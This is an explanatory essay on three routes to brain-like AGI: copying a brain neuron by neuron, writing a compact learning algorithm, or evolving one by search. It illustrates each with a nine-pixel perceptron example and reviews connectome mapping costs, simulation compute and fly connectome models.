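# Does brain-like artificial general intelligence need a compact, scalable learning algorithm, or can neurons and synapses be copied directly?

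## What are the three proposed routes to a brain-like machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of human competence, which could learn a new trade or work out a piece of science without being redesigned for each job. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the same main learning and decision principles as the brain, whether or not it copies any particular brain. People have proposed three ways to build it. Engineers could copy a brain into a computer cell by cell. They could work out the procedure brains use to learn and write it as a program. Or they could use an automated search, modelled on biological evolution, to find that procedure.

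Those who favour writing the program often add that copying the brain is infeasible, and that progress depends on a short algorithm that wires up neurons and synapses, connects them to inputs and outputs, and improves with size. Others often agree that a short algorithm is needed but argue that only evolution could find it. Both positions combine several claims, and people tend to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

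### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a spike when they add up to enough. A spike is a pulse of voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the neuron's output fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's fibre meets another neuron. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse, and it can change with experience.

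The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. The report puts the total number of synapses between 100 and 1,000 trillion. The firmest estimate, for the neocortex (nearly all of the human cortex), is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, or roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. Neurons in the human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at baseline.

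The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion. Lent still defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is too little to affect the argument over brain-like AGI.

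### One small network, obtained three ways

For example, a network could be built to tell apart two pictures, a plus sign and an X, each drawn on a three-by-three grid of pixels that are either lit (1) or dark (0). The plus sign lights the centre pixel and the four directly above, below and beside it, while the X lights the centre and the four corners. The network is a single artificial neuron with nine inputs, one per pixel, and each input has a weight that represents a synapse's strength. The neuron multiplies each pixel's value by its weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1, for "plus", if the total is above zero, and 0, for "X", otherwise.

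Copying requires a network that already does the job. Suppose one has weights of +1 on the four side pixels, −1 on the corners and 0 at the centre. The plus scores 4 and the X scores −4, so the network gets both right. Someone can enter the same nine weights into a second machine, and it will work too, even if they don't know where the weights came from or why they work.

To write the program instead, start with all nine weights at zero and add one line, which the computer applies after each picture:

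change in weight = (*t* − *y*) × *x*

Here *x* is the pixel, *y* is the network's output and *t* is the right answer. We can work through an example by hand, starting with the plus. The total is 0, so the network outputs 0 when it should output 1, and the weights on the five lit pixels rise to 1. Next comes the X. Its centre pixel has a weight of 1, so the total is 1 and the network wrongly outputs 1, meaning "plus". The centre weight drops back to 0 and the corner weights fall to −1. The network now gets both pictures right, so the line makes no more changes. The weights are the same nine numbers the copyist read off.

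That line is a learning rule, which specifies how connection strengths, or weights, change with activity, error or reward. A learning algorithm is the rule together with the architecture it works on (one neuron, nine inputs) and the objective (right answers on two pictures). The trained network is the result, which here is nine weights. Much confusion about "understanding the brain" comes from mixing these up, since a person can know the rule completely without knowing what the final weights will be.

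Someone who can't think of the rule can try to evolve it. They start with a more general formula, change in weight = (*a* × *t* + *b* × *y* + *c*) × *x*, and make a hundred versions with random values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Each version trains a new network. They keep the versions whose networks sort the pictures best, change their numbers slightly, and repeat the process. The version with *a* = 1 and the other two at zero dies out. It strengthens the weights for the plus pixels whenever a plus appears but never corrects anything after an X. Because the two pictures share the centre pixel, its network ends up answering "plus" to both. The version with *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0 is the hand-written rule above, and it survives.

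Breeding involves two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a single network learns from its pictures, as an animal learns during its life. The outer loop is the search over designs, which evolution carried out for animals and engineers or a search program carry out for machines. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes the outer loop as slow and needing many trials, but selecting designs by real outcomes such as death or reproductive fitness. The inner loop is faster and needs fewer trials, but it may optimize for the wrong thing.

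In the toy search, a person chose the form of the line and left only three numbers open. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, emphasizes the human's role in such a search in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He considers adjusting a few understandable settings within a human design to be ordinary engineering, and he expects plenty of it. Evolution designed the brain's algorithm from scratch. A search that truly imitated evolution would do the same, and its programmers would be unable to describe how the result worked. He thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive that way.

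### A short program can produce an enormous network

With a million pixels instead of nine, the copyist has a million numbers to read off, while the learning rule is still one line. A compact program here means one that is short to write down, measured in bits or lines of code, though the network it produces can be as large as the hardware allows. Brains show the same disproportion. Michael Nielsen points out in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

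A compact algorithm is not necessarily scalable. An algorithm is scalable if it performs better as neurons, connections, data or computation are added, without a redesign. The one-line rule is not scalable. It can't learn to tell whether the number of lit pixels in a picture is odd or even, however many pictures it gets, because no set of weights on a single neuron can compute this. Extra layers of neurons would make the task possible, but the rule doesn't specify how to change weights in the middle of a network, where the right answer for each neuron is unknown. To count as the brain's algorithm, a rule would have to be short and still work at 100 trillion synapses.

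Nielsen likes the idea of a simple algorithm and recommends that researchers act as though one exists, but he doesn't believe anyone will find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that produces general intelligence. So a person can think the algorithm is tiny compared with the brain's wiring and still expect it to be a substantial piece of software.

### What counts as a copy

A machine that checks only the top middle pixel, and outputs "plus" if it is lit and "X" if it is not, would match the trained network on the two original pictures. If that pixel is darkened in the plus sign, the trained network still totals 3 and outputs "plus", but the simpler machine outputs "X". Zanichelli and colleagues would call the simpler machine a simulation, meaning that it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing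 the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. A whole brain emulation does this for a brain, and they reserve "whole" for models that include at least 90 per cent of its neurons.

Their own example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but the diary contains too little information to determine the structure of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation of the brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

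Nobody yet knows how much detail a copy of the brain needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the copy might also need hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the states of individual molecules. Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, suspects that evolution has made use of many incidental physical properties. For example, a dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, also acts as a spring when something tugs on it. A copy that omits a property the brain depends on won't work properly. Someone writing a learning algorithm can ignore such properties, provided that the algorithm's principle works without them.

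The routes can also be combined. In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen calls the choice between copying a brain and learning from scratch a false dichotomy, and collects experiments that train ordinary artificial networks on brain scans or on records of where people look. In the nine-pixel case, this would mean telling the learner which pixels a practised person focuses on. Some of the network's knowledge would then come from a person, but the network would not emulate anyone's brain. Branwen concedes that these methods were not necessarily the best on any task, and guesses that more data would usually work better.

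### Four claims that people run together

Infeasibility is the claim that copying a brain is out of reach. Compactness is the claim that a short algorithm underlies intelligence, and discovery is the claim that only evolution can find such an algorithm. Necessity is the claim that general intelligence needs such an algorithm, so a machine built on other principles will fall short.

If copying a brain proved infeasible, that would not be evidence that a compact learning algorithm exists. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that intelligence comes from a "vast diversity" of mechanisms with no single principle behind them. If he was right and scanning also fails, engineers would have to solve hundreds of separate problems without a short cut. Both routes could also work, as they did for the nine-pixel network, which was easy to copy and had a one-line rule behind it.

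A short program can still be hard to find. A program of 100 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols, is one of 10<sup>200</sup> possibilities. Compactness and discovery could therefore both be true. Byrnes accepts compactness but rejects discovery. He argues that automated design suits things that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as an image classifier with millions of weights. Learning algorithms, he says, take so much compute to run that searching over them is impractical, and they rest on a few general principles that people can understand. This is a decent reason to expect people to find the algorithm before an automated search does, but it doesn't show that they can find it at all. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, by contrast, defends a version of discovery that starts from how brains grow.

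Evolution has produced general intelligence, but that one success can't establish the discovery claim that no other method can produce it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who wants machines to design AI, says that automated search is the only approach we can be certain will work, because it has already worked on Earth. But Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, adds that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that building AI by hand might still succeed first.

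The necessity claim is independent of the other three. The science historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. If he is right and such networks reach general intelligence anyway, then necessity is false, but brains may still run on a short algorithm and scanning them may still be hopeless.

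Copying requires only that the infeasibility claim be false; it would work even if the brain were a collection of unrelated tricks that only evolution could have assembled. Writing the algorithm requires the compactness claim to be true, at least in Nielsen's loose sense, and the discovery claim to be false. Infeasibility would be a reason to prefer writing, but writing doesn't depend on it. Breeding requires a search that finishes on affordable computers. Compactness would help by shrinking the search, and discovery would rule out writing the algorithm by hand, but breeding could succeed without either. The necessity claim matters to those who say that every route but their own will fail, but it isn't needed to justify trying a route.

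The answer affects where money should go, how much warning people would get, and whether anyone would understand the result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation and that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, while Clune wants machine-learning researchers to shift a substantial share of their investment to automated search. Emulation is a poor investment if copying is hopeless, and automated search is a poor one if people can write the algorithm themselves. Copying would probably advance in public view, from worm to fly to mouse, with large scanning facilities along the way. A compact algorithm might start working on existing computers soon after someone wrote it. The people who wrote it would know the learning rule, though not what the trained network had learned. People who copied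 a brain could run it without understanding it at all, and Clune expects that a successful search would also produce a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand.

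## What would it take to copy a brain neuron by neuron?

In the nine-pixel example, copying meant reading nine numbers off a machine that already worked. Nobody can do that with a brain, because the synapses are too small to see without cutting up the tissue, the spikes stop when the animal dies, and a picture of a synapse doesn't show the molecules that set its strength. Anyone copying a brain has to gather the information in pieces, by different methods and usually from different animals.

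Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues use its definition of emulation and review progress since then. Emulation has five steps: researchers record the living brain, fix and image the dead tissue, trace the wiring, set the model's parameters, and run the model.

### Recording the living brain

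Recordings of neural activity help modellers work out how each neuron responds to its inputs and check the finished model against real activity. To record many neurons at once, researchers mostly use calcium imaging. They engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. Implanted electrodes are fast enough to detect single spikes, but they usually record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons.

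Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment, in any species, that recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Even these recordings miss much of what the neurons do. Calcium imaging typically takes 1 to 30 frames a second, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. Sessions last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still. Brains also use hundreds of chemical signals to adjust how circuits work, but sensors exist for only a small fraction of them.

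A small brain isn't necessarily easy to record. According to Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which accompanied the emulation report, a crawling worm's head swings almost twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. Researchers record less than a third of the worm's neurons when it moves freely.

Mammal brains are hard to record because they have so many neurons. The largest recording in mice filmed about a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons assumes that a full recording needs 200 readings per neuron per second, which comes to 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Many neurons also lie too deep for a microscope to see, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

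Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They would rather learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its activity, then apply what they learn to structural maps of mouse or human brains. This plan depends on solving that prediction problem, which nobody has yet done.

### Fixing and imaging the tissue

The next goal is a connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which others through synapses. Researchers kill the animal, fix its brain chemically to preserve its structure, and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope then images each slice in enough detail to show individual synapses. Fixed tissue doesn't change, so imaging can take years, and the physical limits on recording don't apply. But the images show shape and very little chemistry. They don't show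 which receptors a synapse uses or the locations of a neuron's ion channels, the protein pores that carry its electrical currents.

The largest human sample imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for its share of the brain, 0.00007 per cent and 0.000001 per cent. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the true share is roughly 0.00008 per cent, close to the larger figure. The smaller figure may be the fraction 0.0000008, rounded up and mislabelled as a percentage.

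Storing the images is a problem in itself. A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> cubes 10 nanometres on a side. At two bytes per cube, images of a whole human brain would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10<sup>21</sup> bytes), in line with the emulation report's range of 2 to 2.8. Images of a mouse brain would need about a thousandth of a zettabyte. The best compression methods have shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the human images to around 20 million terabytes.

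Very little of the raw image data describes the wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo whose author relied heavily on the language model Claude for the estimates, allows 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. At that rate, the finished wiring diagram would take about two petabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the raw images. But all the images must be collected first, and the author estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion.

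Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its width, so that ordinary light microscopes can make out synapses. They can also attach glowing antibodies to particular proteins, which recovers some of the missing chemistry. The memo's estimate for a human brain is about $4 billion, but only if someone can combine this preparation with much faster microscopes. The most advanced version so far took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

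### Tracing and proofreading the wiring

Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and assembles its shape. It sometimes cuts one neuron into fragments or fuses two together. Either mistake changes the circuit, so people proofread the results. In the human cubic millimetre, they have fully proofread 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. According to the forum memo, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, the whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

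Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, to roughly $100 per neuron in recent larval zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also large and intricately branched, which makes their reconstructions harder to proofread.

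Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the project could take about five years and cost $100 million.

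His three reasons are expansion microscopy, a neuron-tracing tool from Google called PATHFINDER, and protein barcodes from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organization. The barcodes make each neuron light up in a distinct colour so that software can match its broken pieces. Proofreading made up more than nine-tenths of the Wellcome estimate, which would have been at least $7 billion even with free microscopes. Most of the saving therefore has to come from the barcodes and PATHFINDER.

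The $100 million figure is a forecast that depends on methods nobody has used together on a whole mouse brain. The barcodes are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, and finishing in five years would require about 170 parallel streams of work running around the clock. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its 120,000 neurons.

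Still, others share Schons's optimism about mice. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman (who works at E11 Bio) and Koene also think that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible, but that human ones are further off. If a mouse connectome did cost $100 million, a human one would cost about $240 billion at the same price per cubic millimetre.

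### Setting the parameters

Even with a perfect connectome, a working model would need values for how strongly each synapse acts, how fast each neuron recovers after a spike, and much else. By Schons's count, even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. Researchers with recordings can adjust these until the model neurons fire as the real ones did, but many different settings may fit the same recording. To choose between them, experimenters need to switch particular neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from one animal are very rare.

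The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung described a possible shortcut in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book published in Scientific American. Neurons of the same type generally behave alike, so modellers could study each type once and use the result for every cell of that type. A copy would need a connectome and a much smaller catalogue of neuron types. This should work better for people than for worms. The worm's 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron (with its twin on the other side of the body) needs its own model. This is partly why the worm is still hard to emulate nearly four decades after researchers mapped its wiring.

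In practice, modellers borrow data more freely than Seung proposed. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes a 4.2-million-neuron model of part of a young rat's cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* explains that, to get enough data, the modellers applied measurements from mice to rats, from adults to juveniles, and from two subregions to the whole area. The journal eLife judged that the method had solid support, but that so many assumptions could have compounding effects that are hard to untangle.

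Ruohan Zhang and colleagues treat measurement as the main limit in a 2026 review, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*. They would rank brain models by how much biological data constrains them, rather than by how many neurons a computer can run, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Their goal is a "digital twin", which represents one living person and keeps changing as that person changes. Electron microscopy can't track those changes because it needs dead tissue. A brain-like AGI wouldn't have to track one person's changes, but like any copy, it would still face the problem of getting enough data to set its parameters correctly.

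AGI also needs to learn, an ability that many brain models leave out. A copy with fixed synapses could take in information and respond, but it could never learn a new trade. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that such a copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To make it behave plausibly for longer, modellers would have to know how synapses change over hours and days. They can't watch this happen across an intact brain, because imaging at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue.

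The author suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and measuring their molecular state at set times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many it would take. A scan might supply the brain's architecture and the synaptic strengths it has already learned, but someone copying a brain would still have to discover the learning rule that changes those strengths.

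### Running the model

Suppose someone has solved all of this and only needs a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Their estimates cover neurons modelled as single points and neurons split into five connected compartments. The table shows their figures multiplied by the number of neurons. A petaflop per second is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The last row assumes graphics chips (GPUs) with 288 gigabytes of memory, the most they found on one chip.

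| | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.02–0.28 petaflops per second | 26–344 petaflops per second |
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |
| GPUs needed to hold the model | 4–8 | 4,500–9,000 |

One of these GPUs can do around 0.1 petaflops, roughly enough arithmetic for a mouse brain, but the model won't fit in its memory. At the same rate, the arithmetic for a human brain would take 260 to 3,400 GPUs, fewer than are needed just to hold the model. Schons gives a higher total of 20,000 GPUs, while the forum memo gives 10,000 to 40,000, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

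The multiplication assumes that a human neuron takes no more resources to simulate than a mouse neuron. It also leaves out communication between chips, the mechanisms of learning, most of the brain's chemistry, and any body or surroundings for the brain to interact with.

Memory and communication run short before arithmetic because each spike requires many look-ups but little calculation. When a neuron fires, its spike reaches thousands of other neurons. For each of them, the computer looks up the synapse's target and strength, then adds one number to a running total. If 100 trillion synapses each carry one spike a second, the additions come to 0.1 petaflops, which a single GPU could manage. But the computer also has to make 100 trillion look-ups a second, scattered through the memory of thousands of machines, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

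*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic while simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes long, while a network link typically needs packets of several kilobytes to run near full speed. Sent one at a time, such messages would use only about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. The team bundled messages and used the natural delays between neurons to send some early. The simulation still sustained only 24 petaflops, about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of the machines it ran on.

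Feng and colleagues also saved memory in a way that wouldn't work for copying a real brain. They had no map of anyone's synapses, so their program draws the connections at random, guided by statistics from brain scans. Because a computer can repeat the same random draw, the program can recreate a synapse each time a spike arrives instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. But synapses that a random-number generator can recreate hold no information about a real brain, and the method works only if they never change. Anyone who wanted to copy a brain, or wanted the model to learn, would have to store every synapse.

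Speed is another difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Schons reports that it ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain, even though the team had cut the average number of synapses per neuron to 600.

### How much detail does each neuron need?

The neurons in CerebroSim are very simple: each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. In 2025 a Japanese and American team used far more detailed neurons to simulate a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the work at SC25, a supercomputing conference. Anton Arkhipov, who led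 the American side, told GeekWire that each neuron was a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate. He said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The team took the properties of the neurons and the connections between brain regions from two Allen Institute databases of measurements from real tissue. The modellers must have inferred the individual synapses, because nobody has scanned a whole mouse cortex in enough detail to map them. The simulation had no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave) and only crude sensory input. Arkhipov acknowledged that getting such a model to run doesn't make it complete or accurate.

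Feng and colleagues estimate that the Fugaku run reached 7.31 petaflops. It took 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity in 9 million neurons (the more exact count), which works out to about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. The highest figure behind the table above is 4 million, so a neuron in the Fugaku run needs at least 6,500 times as much computation. At that rate, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 2.2 million petaflops, some 800 times LineShine's theoretical peak. The true requirement would be lower, since most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that need fewer compartments. Even so, the choice of neuron model can change the amount of computation needed by a factor of tens of thousands.

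In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) studied how complicated one neuron is. They fed many patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well, whereas the "neuron" in the nine-pixel example is one unit in one layer. When they removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors let nearby inputs on the same branch strengthen one another, which can't happen in a neuron that simply adds up its inputs.

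This gives good reason to doubt that the simplest model neurons capture everything a cortical cell does, though the networks imitated another model, not a living cell. It is harder to say whether a working copy needs the extra complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues required a close match to one cell's output, and a brain might tolerate neurons that are slightly off. Seung wrote that adding up weighted inputs approximates many neurons well but fails badly for some. Simple model neurons already reproduce some feeding and grooming circuits in the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to answer the question in worms, fish and flies, where they can add a detail to the model or remove one and see whether it still matches the animal.

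### Impossible, unaffordable or slow?

The strongest argument that copying a brain neuron by neuron is impossible concerns recording. Physical limits may rule out copying a mammal's brain if a working model requires recordings of nearly all its neurons. But if researchers can instead infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, no other step looks impossible in principle. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the recordings are necessary, so it doesn't justify the claim that copying can't be done.

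Copying a human brain is unaffordable today. Imaging alone might cost $4 billion to $100 billion, and proofreading by hand would take more work than anyone could pay for. But the methods are improving quickly, and proofreading could become much cheaper if software takes over the work. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so a price in the tens of billions wouldn't be prohibitive if people wanted the result enough.

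If copying a brain neuron by neuron is "infeasible", the best-supported reason is that it would take longer than other routes. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* extrapolates trends in computing and brain mapping, and estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain could arrive around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons, who suggests that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that it could cost ten times as much and take a further 20 to 50 years.

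The memo's author expects AGI by other means within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would be too soon for emulation to be the first route. The author also thinks funding on the scale of today's AI spending would speed up emulation, but doesn't expect anyone to provide it before AGI arrives.

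## Does a copied wiring diagram behave like the brain it came from?

People who want to copy a brain hope that they won't have to understand it. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people building ordinary AI must find algorithms that can replace nearly everything useful a brain does, while people building an emulation only need to replace what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal states and send signals out. They would also need scans and fast computers, but the simpler the cells, the less there is to scan and compute. On this view, copying a brain is easier than building ordinary AI if a good model of a brain cell is simpler than a good model of a brain.

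Hanson bets that brain cells are simpler than the system they form. Humans do a very wide range of tasks, and a system that does all of them may have to be complex even if each task is simple. But in the parts of the brain that people have managed to emulate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, the cells seem to do something simple. One reader, who had spent a few semesters simulating neural networks, replied that in practice a network with a basic learning rule was much easier to model than a real neuron with all its chemistry. That is a fair point about detailed cell models, but it doesn't refute Hanson, because a simple network with a simple rule isn't a model of a brain.

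If Hanson is right, a good wiring diagram and a fairly crude model neuron should reproduce much of what an animal does. The adult fruit fly is the best place to check this because its brain is the largest with a finished connectome.

### A fly brain built from synapse counts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of the fly's brain. All the model neurons work the same way and differ only in their connections. Each one's voltage, *v*, rises with incoming signals and leaks back towards its resting level:

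d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

Here *g* is the input from other neurons, *V*<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts, and *T*, which sets the speed of the leak, is 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron spikes, *g* jumps by the weight of the connection and then fades within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and returns to rest.

The weights come almost entirely from the map:

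weight = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. The team based the signs on software predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger. They adjusted only the last number, so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises the next neuron's voltage by about 0.04 millivolts. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron needs spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment.

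The feeding neuron, MN9, helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired strongly in every simulation, but it did so in only 1 simulation out of 100 after they shuffled the weights at random. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring.

The team then tested the model against real flies using optogenetics, a method of engineering chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. They activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. Of the 11 types that the model had predicted would make the proboscis extend, 10 did. Of the 95 that it had predicted would do nothing, 4 made the proboscis extend. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but someone who guessed "nothing" every time would have been right about 92. The 10 hits out of 11 are therefore better evidence than the overall score.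 Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and the flies behaved that way. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, one group of sensory neurons makes 78 synapses onto a key neuron, so a synapse count alone would probably have suggested strong activation. The model predicted that the group would not activate the neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

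Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom. In a real fly, Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit to fire. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The model's results also depend on some assumptions about chemistry. The chemical messenger glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but the team assumed that it always inhibits them. When they assumed the opposite, the false-positive rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

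Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates, and the model has no internal states such as hunger. But it can identify which neurons matter on a short path from taste to muscle, which is more than many people would have expected from synapse counts and signs.

### Training the numbers that the map leaves out

Giving every synapse in a brain the same strength is crude. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and used a computer to find the values the wiring diagram doesn't provide. Their model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This reduces the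 number of unknown values from over a million to 734.

The team trained the models to estimate motion in video clips, using backpropagation, the standard method of computing how much each connection in an artificial network contributed to the error. The training used no recordings of fly neurons, so the team could check the results against 26 earlier studies of real ones. Some fly neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32 types whose preference was already known. The main motion detectors in the models were two families of neurons, T4 and T5, as they are in the fly. When the team kept the wiring but gave the unknown numbers random values, the models' predictions were still right about preferences for light or dark but poor for the direction of motion.

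The wiring and the task together still don't determine how each neuron behaves. The team trained 50 models with the same map on the same clips and looked at T4c, a neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in some models, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct models beat the ones that had the direction backwards by less than 0.4 per cent. A single measurement of T4c in a living fly would rule out the wrong models, and the remaining ones would also be right about two of the neurons that feed into it.

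This method needs a task that describes what the circuit is for. Such a task is easy to write down for motion detection, but nobody could write one for the whole human cortex. A poorly chosen task might also train the model cells to do something the real cells never did. *Jaxley* (2025) describes a network built around 64 detailed models of cells from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Training about 106,000 parameters enabled the network to recognize handwritten digits, but that isn't evidence that the real cells did this in the animal.

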